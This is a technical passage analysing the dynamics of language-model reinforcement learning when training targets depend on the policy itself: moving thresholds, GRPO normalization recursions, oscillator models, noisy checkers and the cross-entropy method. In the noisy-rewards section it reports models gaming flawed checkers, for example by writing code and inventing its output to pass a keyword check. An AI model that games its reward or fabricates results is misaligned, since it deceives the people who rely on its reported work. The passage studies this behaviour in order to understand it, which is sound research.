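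For a language model, $f$ is the expected policy-gradient update, which treats the current target as fixed. It is therefore not always the gradient of a single objective, so solutions of the differential equation can circle as well as climb. A fixed point attracts nearby paths if every eigenvalue of the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at that point has a negative real part. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, sampling noise will eventually push the policy away from the fixed point. The 50–50 policy under a weak penalty in the previous section is an example of such an unstable point.

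Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) explain in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* why moderate feedback does not prevent convergence. They compare the model's gradient on the current data with its gradient on data from the stable point. The two differ by at most $\rho = \varepsilon L/\gamma$ times the length of the second gradient. The angle between them is therefore at most 30 degrees if $\rho$ is 0.5, and at most about 64 degrees if it is 0.9. For any $\rho$ below 1 the angle is less than 90 degrees, so a small enough step brings the model closer to the stable point on average. The difference between the gradients also shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so it leaves no permanent offset.

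### What a constant step size does

Many training runs keep the learning rate constant for long periods, which breaks the condition on the squared steps. The policy then approaches a stable point but keeps hovering around it. For $f(x) = gx + h - x$, setting the variance after an update equal to the variance before it gives

$$V = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{(1-g)\,\big(2 - \eta(1-g)\big)} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(1-g)}.$$

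With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the statistic's typical distance from the fixed point is 0.07 without feedback and 0.22 when $g = 0.9$. At $g = 1$ the variance grows without limit, and the statistic's typical displacement is 1 after 10,000 updates and 2 after 40,000.

A simulation by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao shows the same pattern. They used a constant step of 0.01 to estimate two means, each of which depended on the current estimate of the other. The squared error fell exponentially, then levelled off at a value that depended on both the step size and the strength of the feedback. Halving the step roughly halves this remaining squared error but doubles the number of updates needed to reach it.

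### Tracking a quantile

Some rewards compare a response with a median or another quantile of the policy's outputs. A trainer can estimate a quantile without storing old samples. To track the value $b$ that a fraction $q$ of samples fall below, it applies the rule

$$b_{k+1} = b_k + r\,\big(q - \mathbf{1}[z_k \le b_k]\big),$$

where $z_k$ is the new sample and the bracket equals 1 if $z_k \le b_k$ and 0 otherwise. For the median, $b$ goes up by $r/2$ after a sample above it and down by $r/2$ after any other. For the cutoff of the top quarter, $q = 0.75$, so $b$ rises by $0.75r$ or falls by $0.25r$. The average movement is $r(q - F(b))$, where $F(b)$ is the probability that a sample is at most $b$, and this is zero exactly at the desired quantile. Robbins and Monro used quantile estimation as an application of their method.

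Suppose that response lengths are spread evenly over a range of 400 tokens and the trainer tracks the median with $r = 4$. When the estimate is near the true median, each sample closes about 1% of the gap on average. The estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, compared with about 60 for the median of a fresh group of eight responses. But the estimate can fall by at most 2 tokens per sample, so it lags further and further behind if the policy's responses shorten faster than that. A running average, by contrast, moves faster when the gap is larger.

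### Fast and slow thresholds

When the policy and the threshold both move, the trainer has two step sizes, $a$ for the policy and $r$ for the threshold. Two-timescale theory covers the case where one is much smaller than the other. Formally, both step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions and the ratio of the smaller to the larger tends to zero, as with steps of $1/k$ for the policy and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the threshold.

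A fast threshold almost catches up before the policy changes noticeably. To predict the policy, we can therefore replace the threshold with the value it would reach if the policy were fixed, so it acts like a statistic of the current batch. When the threshold is slow, the policy trains almost to completion against a nearly fixed target and then follows the target as it slowly moves, much like a gradual version of repeated retraining.

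These two arrangements can produce different final policies. Suppose training against a frozen threshold makes the policy stop producing one kind of response altogether. A later change in the threshold cannot bring that response back, because the trainer reinforces only what it samples. A threshold that updated faster might have changed before the response disappeared.

### A linear model of a lagging threshold

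A model with two variables shows how feedback and lag interact. It is an illustration, and no language model follows it exactly. The policy statistic $x$ and the threshold $b$ change together at each step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + a\,(g\,b_k + h - x_k), \qquad b_{k+1} = b_k + r\,(x_k - b_k),$$

with $a$ and $r$ between 0 and 1. The policy moves towards $gb + h$, and the threshold moves towards the policy. If $g$ is not 1, the only fixed point is $x = b = h/(1-g)$. Distances from it evolve through the matrix

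$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a & ag \\ r & 1-r \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{a+r}{2} \pm \frac12\sqrt{(a-r)^2 + 4arg},$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the two eigenvalues. The model converges if both have an absolute value below 1.

The eigenvalues are the roots of $p(\lambda) = \lambda^2 - (2-a-r)\lambda + (1-a)(1-r) - arg$. Both lie inside the unit circle when $p(1)$ and $p(-1)$ are positive and the product of the roots is below 1. Since $p(1) = ar(1-g)$, the gain has to be below 1, and $p(-1)$ is then positive for every allowed $a$ and $r$. The product is below 1 when $ar(1-g) < a + r$. Together these conditions give

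$$1 - \frac1a - \frac1r \;<\; g \;<\; 1.$$

When $a = r = 0.5$, the lower limit is −3. Each case in the table starts at $x = b = 8$ and has no noise. The scale's zero is arbitrary.

| Gain $g$ | Anchor $h$ | Eigenvalues | $x$ over six steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 8, 6, 5, 4.25, 3.63, 3.09, 2.64 | Converges to 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 ± 0.5i | 8, 0, −4, −4, −2, 0, 1 | Spirals inward |
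| −3 | 0 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | 8, −8, −16, −8, 8, 16, 8 | Repeats every six steps |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | Stays put, but wanders under noise |
| 1 | −10 | 1 and 0 | 8, 3, 0.5, −2, −4.5, −7, −9.5 | Falls by 2.5 per step without end |

In the fourth case, every pair with $x = b$ is a fixed point. Without noise, the average of $x$ and $b$ stays constant, so nothing corrects a random error in it. If each policy update adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, the average shifts by half of that error at each step, and after 400 steps it has typically moved by 10.

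In the last case, the policy's target is always 10 below the threshold, and the threshold follows the policy down. The gap between policy and threshold settles at 5, and both fall at $ar|h|/(a+r)$, or 2.5 per step. Lowering $r$ to 0.01 cuts the speed to about 0.1 per step, so a slow threshold slows the fall but does not stop it. A length budget based on a moving average of the model's own lengths can fall in the same way.

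Even a weak anchor to a fixed length stops responses from shrinking, though perhaps not soon enough. Suppose the policy still aims 10 tokens lower than it otherwise would, but its aim now gives 10% weight to a fixed length of 300 tokens and 90% to the threshold $b$. The aim is then $0.9b + 30 - 10$, and the length settles at 200 tokens. If the fixed length has 5% weight, the length settles at 100 tokens. At 3%, the fixed point would be −33 tokens, so responses shrink until something else stops them.

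### When a lag brings back oscillation

The previous section showed that half steps nearly eliminate the oscillation when the feedback is −1.2 and the target follows the policy without lag. If the threshold is a running average with $r = 0.5$, the policy overshoots and swings back, but by less each time. Making the average slower doesn't destabilize this model, since a smaller $r$ moves the lower limit on $g$ down.

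A threshold that stays frozen and then jumps is more dangerous. Suppose the trainer sets $b$ equal to $x$ and keeps it there for $N$ policy updates before setting it again. Over each such period, the distance from the fixed point changes by a factor of

$$g + (1-a)^N(1-g).$$

With half steps and a gain of −1.2, this factor is −0.1 if the trainer resets the threshold at every update, −0.93 at every third update, and −1.06 at every fourth. Swings grow under the last schedule. As $N$ increases, the factor approaches $g$, and training again behaves like full retraining. Sampling responses from an older policy causes a related delay, which the next section examines for GRPO.

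The order of the updates also matters. If the trainer updates the running average first and then uses the new value to update the policy, the lower limit for $a = r = 0.5$ moves from −3 to −9.

Experiments in which data reacts to the model support the case for smaller moves, with exceptions. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao simulated people who changed their data to get a better classification. Under full retraining, the model oscillated wildly. The model converged when they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the current model, although a stronger penalty than necessary slowed it down. In the linear model, such a penalty has the same effect as a smaller step. Their theorems did not cover feedback this strong, and they left the explanation open.

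However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that waiting can help. Their "lazy" scheme makes several updates on data from one model before deploying the new one. When they estimated a mean with positive feedback, the greedy scheme did better under weak feedback and the lazy one under strong feedback. This fits the formula above, because a longer wait lowers the factor towards $g$ without making it negative when the gain is between 0 and 1. The lazy scheme also did clearly better in a credit-scoring simulation with feedback far above the proven limit, so waiting can help even beyond that limit.

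### Data and environments that respond gradually

The trainer chooses how quickly its own threshold moves, but people and other outside systems adapt at their own pace. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study data that depend on the current model and also on the previous data. A loan applicant, for example, may need months to build up a credit history after a bank changes its rules. They prove that the expected squared distance from the stable point is at most

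$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \eta_i\,\frac{\gamma - \varepsilon L}{2}\right)\|\theta_0 - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|^2 \;+\; C\,\eta_k.$$

The product shrinks as the effect of the starting point fades, while the remaining term is proportional to the current step size. With a constant step size, the model therefore keeps hovering around the stable point, while steps of order $1/k$ make it converge at the rate $1/k$. The limit on the feedback is the same as for data that respond immediately, but the theorem also limits the step size, more tightly when the data take longer to settle after the model changes.

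One of their tests closely matches the linear model. Each data point was a weighted average of the previous one and a noisy draw whose mean was $10 + 0.1\theta$, and the model moved towards the data. This is a lagging threshold with a gain of 0.1 and an anchor of 10, updated before the policy. The estimates converged to the stable value of 11.1 at the predicted rate. Making the data change more slowly reduced the error in this test because the averaging removed noise, but slower responses slightly delayed convergence in a credit-scoring test.

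These guarantees assume a strongly convex loss, which neural networks lack. Li and Wai give a weaker result for other losses. After $K$ steps with step sizes of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, the expected squared slope of the true performative loss at a randomly chosen step is of order $\log K/\sqrt{K} + c_0$. The constant $c_0$ reflects how much the data change in response to the model, and more training does not remove it. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that without convexity, one can expect training to reach only points where the slope is small, not to converge exactly to a stable model. A small slope doesn't determine which of several possible policies training will reach.

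*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier framework of Mandal and colleagues to environments where each round's rewards and transitions depend on the previous ones as well as on the current policy. If the policy stays fixed, the environment converges, and each round multiplies its distance from the limit by at most some factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, completing 99% of the adjustment can take 44 rounds.

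They compare three ways to retrain. The developer can retrain after every round, keep each policy for several rounds and retrain on data from only the last one, or keep it for several rounds and retrain on data from all of them, with more weight on recent rounds. Waiting several rounds weakens the penalty that their proof requires, especially if the environment depends strongly on its own past but only weakly on the policy. Combining data from those rounds also reduces the number of new samples needed in each round.

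Rank and colleagues ran their experiment in a grid world where one agent proposed moves and another overrode some of them. In each round, the overriding agent kept part of its old policy and replaced the rest with a response to the first agent's latest policy. The combined method settled fastest whether the replaced share was 50% or 15%. They suggest this is probably because it used more samples at each retraining. They measured the distance from the average of the last ten results in the same run, which shows how quickly each method settled but not how good the final policy was.

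### Aspiration levels in economics

Economists have studied a similar moving threshold in human decisions, called an aspiration level. It separates satisfying payoffs from disappointing ones, and it moves towards the payoffs the person receives.

In Börgers and Sarin's *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000), a person becomes more likely to repeat a choice if its reward was above their aspiration level and less likely if it was below. They show that a moving aspiration level can improve long-run results, because a fixed one may be so high that even the best option falls short of it. But a moving level can also cause lasting departures from the best choice through probability matching, in which people choose options roughly in proportion to how often each one succeeds.

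A simplified rule with a fixed standard of success shows how matching arises. Suppose option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, and let $p$ be the probability of choosing A. After a success, the chosen option's probability moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way to 1, and after a failure it moves the same fraction of the way to 0. Averaged over the four combinations of choice and result, $p$ changes by $\alpha(0.7 - p)$ per trial. The person therefore hovers around choosing A 70% of the time and succeeds about 58% of the time, while always choosing A would succeed 70% of the time.

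The policy gradient avoids this problem because its average update to the log-odds of A is proportional to $p(1-p)(0.7-0.3)$, which favors A at every $p$ between 0 and 1. Subtracting an aspiration level from the reward would leave this average unchanged, as would subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the response. The matching comes from how the simplified rule turns successes and failures into changes in probability.

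Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two players who repeat a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player switches actions only after a payoff below their aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow past payoffs, with occasional small random shocks. They prove that if aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

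Slow updating can help players return to cooperation after a shock. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a shock makes one player defect, the other soon defects too, and both now get 1. If their aspirations update slowly, they still expect about 3, so they keep switching until both happen to cooperate again. Fast aspirations could drop to 1 before that happens, and mutual defection would then satisfy both players. The speed at which the threshold updates can therefore affect which of two self-consistent outcomes the players reach.

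Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, give a whole population one aspiration level, based on a statistic such as the population's average payoff. This resembles comparing each response with a group average, except that dissatisfied players switch actions instead of following a gradient.

A reward for reaching one's own average resembles the choice rule in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001). The decision maker chooses whichever gamble is most likely to meet a target centered on the average of all past outcomes. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that if all payoffs and targets have symmetric distributions, the target settles and the choices converge to the gamble with the highest expected payoff. With symmetric payoffs, a gamble has a better than even chance of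 beating the current average exactly when its expected payoff exceeds that average.

Skewed payoffs break this link. Suppose a safe option always pays 1 and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2. Someone who has always chosen the safe option has a target of 1, their average payoff so far. The safe option meets that target every time and the risky one only 20% of the time, so the person never switches. Rewarding responses for reaching the policy's past average score could similarly favor a reliable but mediocre answer over one with a higher expected score.

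## The group average and spread in GRPO

The average and standard deviation that GRPO uses to standardize rewards change with the policy, much like an aspiration level. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, both statistics depend only on the policy's success rate on the prompt, so it is possible to calculate where training should settle.

### The weights on right and wrong answers

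Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and the group is large. The average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Success rate | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
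| 5% | +4.36 | −0.23 |
| 20% | +2 | −0.5 |
| 50% | +1 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.5 | −2 |
| 95% | +0.23 | −4.36 |

On a hard prompt, GRPO strongly reinforces the rare success and barely penalizes each failure. On an easy prompt it does the reverse.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ gives very hard and very easy prompts more relative weight, but not enough for them to dominate training. Bay and Yearick show that the update from one group equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction that makes its right answers more likely and the average direction that makes its wrong answers more likely. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. Other things being equal, a prompt with a 50% success rate therefore gets 5.3 times the update of a prompt at 5% without the division, and 2.3 times with it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes the same weighting in terms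 of the angle $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. Measured by progress along that angle, GRPO treats all prompts about equally, except those with success rates near 0% or 100%.

With very large groups, dividing by the group's spread would shift more of the total update to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. On the maths problems that Bay and Yearick analyzed, the share going to these problems would rise from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because most groups for these problems contain only right answers or only wrong ones and so give no signal. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and a group needs 69 responses before the prompt gets 95% of its large-group update. Even so, after 150 steps of the simulation, the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of the prompts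 was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

The missing signal is a serious problem in small groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of four, without dividing by the spread, in which 69% of logged groups gave no update. Replacing the group average with a constant, so that right answers always got +1 and wrong ones −1, raised accuracy by 45 percentage points within the same 200 steps. With groups of eight, the gap was about 4 points. By the baseline argument from the first section, the expected updates of the two methods point in the same direction and, for groups of four, differ in size by a factor of about 2.7. The two methods therefore have the same goal, and the accuracy gap reflects differences in speed and noise.

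### A recursion for the success rate

Mroueh works out what happens when the trainer repeatedly optimizes against these advantages with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. In each round, the trainer measures the old policy's success rate, computes the two advantages, and holds them fixed while it finds the best new policy. That policy is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(A(y)/\beta\big).$$

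Every right answer gets the same factor relative to the reference model, and so does every wrong answer. The odds of success are thus the reference model's odds times $\exp\big((A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}})/\beta\big)$. The difference between the advantages is $(1-p)/\sigma + p/\sigma = 1/\sigma$, which gives the recursion

$$p_n = h(p_{n-1}), \qquad h(p) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)}.$$

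Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The group average cancels out, so each round depends on the previous one only through the spread $\sigma$. Without the division by $\sigma$, the exponent would be $-1/\beta$ regardless of the old success rate, so the policy would reach its final success rate in one round.

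Take a reference success rate of 0.2 and a KL weight of 5. The reference odds are 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so the first round multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and the success rate rises to 0.292. The spread is now 0.455, which makes the advantages smaller, and the next round gives 0.280. The one after that gives 0.281, where the success rate stays. (Without the division it would go to 0.234 and stay there.)

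At least one fixed point always exists. The function $h$ is continuous and takes values between 0 and 1, so its graph has to cross the line where output equals input. Mroueh also proves that every fixed point lies above the reference model's success rate, as long as that rate is neither 0 nor 1. The exponential in $h$ is less than 1, so the denominator is less than $1/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $h(p)$ is greater than $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. By the same argument, the success rate is above $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ after every round, but it can still fall from one round to the next, as it does from 0.292 to 0.280. If the reference model never solves a prompt, the success rate stays at zero.

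### Stability and multiple fixed points

A fixed point attracts nearby success rates if the slope of $h$ there is strictly between −1 and 1. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the slope is

$$h'(p^*) = \frac{2p^* - 1}{2\beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}.$$

This feedback gain is negative when the success rate is below one half, where progress increases the spread and so weakens the next update. Above one half, progress reduces the spread and strengthens the next update, so the gain is positive. At a success rate of 0.281, the gain is about −0.10, so each round removes about 90% of the remaining distance.

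There can be more than one fixed point. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the same example has an unstable fixed point near 0.9995 and a stable one at almost exactly 1. When the success rate is near 1, the spread is almost zero, and dividing by it makes the advantages large enough to outweigh the KL penalty. Training that starts from the reference model never reaches this region when the KL weight is 5, but it can with a weaker penalty.

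| KL weight | Success rate over the first rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2, 0.292, 0.280, 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.753, 0.717, 0.697 | 0.681 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.974, above 0.9999 | 1 |

For this prompt, only the fixed point near 1 remains once the KL weight falls below about 0.9. A gradual change in that weight can therefore make the predicted result jump.

Mroueh also found a case that does not converge, with a KL weight of 5 and a reference success rate of 0.001. The success rate goes from 0.001 to 0.352, then to 0.002, 0.143, 0.002, and 0.103. The fixed point is near 0.009, but the gain there is about −1.06, so the recursion keeps overshooting it.

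Small steps avoid these jumps. With large groups and fresh samples, the result of Davis and Recht implies that the expected update is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. This function of the policy stays fixed even though the average and spread keep changing, and Mroueh's fixed points are where its gradient is zero. Small enough steps increase the function, so training cannot cycle. Many other self-referential rewards have no such function. For instance, when one response affects the rewards of others, dividing by the spread can change which mix of answers training settles on. Gao and colleagues calculate a shift of up to 0.19 in the probability of the best answer.

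In the example, the developer is better off with the stable policy than with the performatively optimal one. The trainer subtracts the group average from each reward, so the average advantage is zero for every policy. If the update also accounted for the policy's effect on the average and spread, only the KL penalty would remain, and the best policy would be the reference model. The performatively optimal success rate is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.281 for the stable policy.

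### How closely real training follows the recursion

The recursion assumes that the trainer finds the exact best policy in every round, that the model can represent any policy, and that changes on one prompt don't affect others. It also leaves out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that removes the incentive to move a response's probability more than a set proportion from its old value. Mroueh proves that if the errors over all rounds add up to $\delta$, measured as a distance between policies, the final success rate is within $2\delta$ of the predicted one.

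In Mroueh's experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on grade-school maths problems with a KL weight of 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. As predicted, the success rate hardly changed on problems that the reference model never solved. The average distance from the predicted fixed points shrank before levelling off.

However, the predicted fixed points are much higher than 37.5%. With a KL weight of 0.1, the exponent in the recursion is at least 20 in size, so a single exact round would multiply the odds of success by more than 400 million. Any problem that the reference model solves once in 50 attempts should end up at essentially 100%. The recursion predicts the result of complete optimization, and a short run with small steps can stop far from it. Some problems' success rates also oscillated. Sampling noise or interference between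 problems is a more likely cause than overshooting, because at this KL weight the recursion predicts a direct rise to 1 for any problem with a measurable initial success rate.

### Training as a damped oscillator

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, try to describe the path to the fixed point as well as its location. They summarize the whole policy by its average reward and let $e$ be the distance between this reward and its final value. Near the fixed point, they model training by the equation for a weight on a spring, with friction and random shocks:

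$$M\ddot e + C\dot e + Ke = \sqrt{D/G}\;\xi(t),$$

where time is measured in optimizer steps and dots denote rates of change. The stiffness $K$ is the strength of the pull towards the fixed point. Ghosh and colleagues measure it from the speed of early training instead of predicting it.

The inertia $M$ comes mainly from momentum. Most optimizers add a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to the next one, so the reward tends to keep moving in its current direction. With learning rate $\eta$, each update changes $e$ by $-\eta K e$ plus $\mu$ times the previous change in $e$. Writing this rule as a differential equation gives an inertia of $(1+\mu)/(2\eta)$ and a damping of $(1-\mu)/\eta$.

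The trainer often uses one batch of responses for several updates, so they come from an older policy. If it refreshes the sampling policy every $N$ steps, the model assumes that the pull depends on where the reward was $N$ steps ago. Approximating that earlier value from the current position, speed and acceleration changes the coefficients to

$$M = \frac{1+\mu}{2\eta} + \frac{KN^2}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1-\mu}{\eta} - KN.$$

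Old samples thus add inertia and remove damping. The noise comes from sampling only $G$ responses per prompt, so its variance is proportional to $1/G$. In this model, a larger group reduces the fluctuations without changing the average path.

Damping becomes negative, and the fixed point unstable, when

$$K\eta N > 1-\mu.$$

For the values in one of their tests, $K = 0.12$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.8$, the limit is about 5.6 steps between refreshes. Without momentum it would be about 28.

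The threshold is approximate because the derivation requires the lag to be much shorter than the time training takes to approach the fixed point, and at the threshold the two are equal. Without momentum and with a long lag, the formula gives a threshold of $K\eta N = 1$, but the exact delayed equation becomes unstable only when $K\eta N$ exceeds $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

The oscillator and Mroueh's recursion also differ on very long refresh intervals. In the recursion, the trainer reweights old samples to match the current policy and applies the KL penalty to the current policy, so only the spread is out of date. In the oscillator, Ghosh and colleagues delay the entire pull. The oscillator predicts instability for any sufficiently long interval, but the recursion example that settles at 0.281 does so even though each round runs until the policy is fully optimized. Clipping limits how far a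 real trainer can reweight old samples, so the recursion may overstate stability.

### Tests of the oscillator

Ghosh and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school maths, using groups of 4 and 16 and two random seeds for each combination. They fitted the average training reward with the curve

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t},$$

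which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The curve explained at least 91% of the variance in every case ($R^2 \ge 0.91$). The two group sizes produced roughly the same average path, with less scatter for the larger groups.

This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the mechanism. The starting reward $R_0$, the final reward $R_\infty$ and the speed $\omega$ were fitted to the data, so the test didn't check the formulas for inertia and damping. The fits to held-out reward were also much worse for groups of four, mostly with $R^2$ between 0.55 and 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to too few measurements, since they evaluated the models only every 100 steps.

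None of these runs came near the instability threshold. A separate test of the threshold used a softmax bandit, a toy policy that assigns adjustable probabilities to eight fixed answers. The updates were computed exactly, without sampling noise, and the stiffness was measured in a separate stable run. As the refresh interval grew, the reward first approached its final value smoothly, then overshot once, then oscillated. For small learning rates and long intervals, the boundary between smooth and oscillating paths was close to the predicted threshold. Past this boundary, the oscillations persisted but stayed bounded, because the average reward cannot leave the range of the eight rewards. No one has yet shown the predicted transition in a language model.

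### What a single number leaves out

The average reward can rise smoothly while the policy changes in ways the average doesn't show. In the runs by Ghosh and colleagues, the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell in every model. The 7-billion-parameter model narrowed the most, and a substantial share of its prompts eventually produced groups with identical rewards. Such groups produce no update, so a flat reward curve can mean either that the policy has reached its fixed point or that rewards within groups no longer differ. The spread of rewards also depended on group size in a way the theoretical model doesn't predict.

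The average also hides differences between prompts. In Mroueh's recursion, each prompt has its own reference success rate and its own fixed point, so an average success rate of 50% could mean that the model solves every prompt half the time, or that it always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest.

The success rate also doesn't show which correct answers the model gives. In Mroueh's solution, which includes a KL penalty, correct answers keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model, because their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO without the penalty and finds that the kind of correct solution that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The two policies could have the same success rate at every step.

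### Noisy rewards

Automatic checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, at random. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the exponent in Mroueh's recursion then becomes

$$-\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{F(p)\,(1-F(p))+\varepsilon}}, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-, \qquad F(p) = \rho^+ + Jp.$$

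$F(p)$ is the share of answers the checker accepts, and $J$ is its acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If $J$ is positive, the success rate after every round is still above the reference rate, for the same reason as before.

The policy settles at a lower success rate, though. With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the limit in the main example drops from 0.281 to 0.255, which removes about a third of the improvement. With a KL weight of 0.5, the limit drops from 1 to 0.84. Even a policy that is always right gets some rejections from this checker, so the spread never vanishes and the division no longer produces the huge advantages that drove the success rate to 1. (El Mansouri and colleagues argue for the lower limit as if each recursion had one fixed point, which isn't always true without noise.)

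Rad and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they leave out the KL penalty. In their model, the success rate changes at a speed of

$$\dot p = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{F(p)\,(1-F(p))}}\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The success rate goes to 1 if $J$ is positive and to 0 if it is negative, with no systematic movement if it is zero. Noise that leaves $J$ positive only slows learning, although the slowdown can be large. The failure rate eventually falls as $1/t^2$ with a perfect checker but only as $1/t$ if the checker rejects some right answers. Experiments on Python problems showed the predicted change from improvement to decline at $J = 0$. With a KL penalty, the same noise also lowers the final success rate, because the weaker reward signal does less to offset the pull towards the reference model.

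A trainer that knows the error rates can rescale the rewards so that they are correct on average. But GRPO's standardization cancels this rescaling, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the measured spread with an estimate of what it would be without noise. In one test on grade-school maths, accuracy was 78.4% with clean rewards and 75.7% with noisy ones. Rescaling the noisy rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting the spread as well gave 77.9%.

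All these formulas treat the error rates as constants, but a policy can learn to produce the mistakes a checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. Random errors only delayed learning. A checker that consistently rejected one answer format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and the models stopped improving at a mediocre level.

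Another checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off early. When it was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so the checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome.

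Naturally occurring errors may be milder than contrived ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tried naturally incomplete sets of software tests on three model families. As the theory predicts for a positive $J$, wrong programs that passed the tests did not take over in any family. But their share declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, although the theory predicts that it should eventually fall to zero.

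## Keeping the top fraction of the model's own samples

GRPO learns from every response in a group, weighted by how far its score is from the group's average. A simpler rule keeps only the responses above a cutoff, such as the 90th percentile of the policy's own scores, and trains the policy to produce more like them. A tenth of the samples always pass, so the cutoff rises as the policy improves. Optimization researchers have studied this kind of target since the 1990s, and the main danger they found is that the policy can lose variety before it reaches the best responses.

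### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for high-scoring solutions by repeatedly adjusting a probability distribution over them. *CEoptim* (2015), which describes a software package for the method, sets out the steps of each round:

1. Draw a number of samples from the current distribution.
2. Score the samples and rank them.
3. Keep the best fraction $q$, known as the elite samples. The lowest elite score is the cutoff for that round.
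4. Refit the distribution to the elite samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make those samples most probable.

For a normal distribution, the new mean and standard deviation are those of the elite samples. For strings of zeros and ones, the new probability of a one at each position is the fraction of elite samples with a one there. For a language model, the last step would be supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses.

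Suppose the score of a number $x$ is $x$ itself, so that larger is always better, without limit. The distribution is normal, the search keeps the best 10%, and samples are unlimited. The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.282 standard deviations above the mean. Its average lies

$$d = \frac{\phi(1.282)}{0.1} = 1.755$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Its variance is $1 + 1.282\,d - d^2 = 0.169$ times the original, so the standard deviation shrinks to 0.411 of its value.

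| Rounds completed | Mean | Standard deviation | Cutoff for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.411 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.169 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.070 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 0.029 | 2.93 |

Each move of the mean is 0.411 times the one before, so the moves add up to $1.755/(1-0.411) = 2.98$ and the mean never gets past that point. The average score and the cutoff rise every round and then level off, as they would if the search had found the best value. But the starting distribution produces a number above 2.98 about once in 700 draws, so a first batch of 1,000 samples would have roughly a three-in-four chance of containing one.

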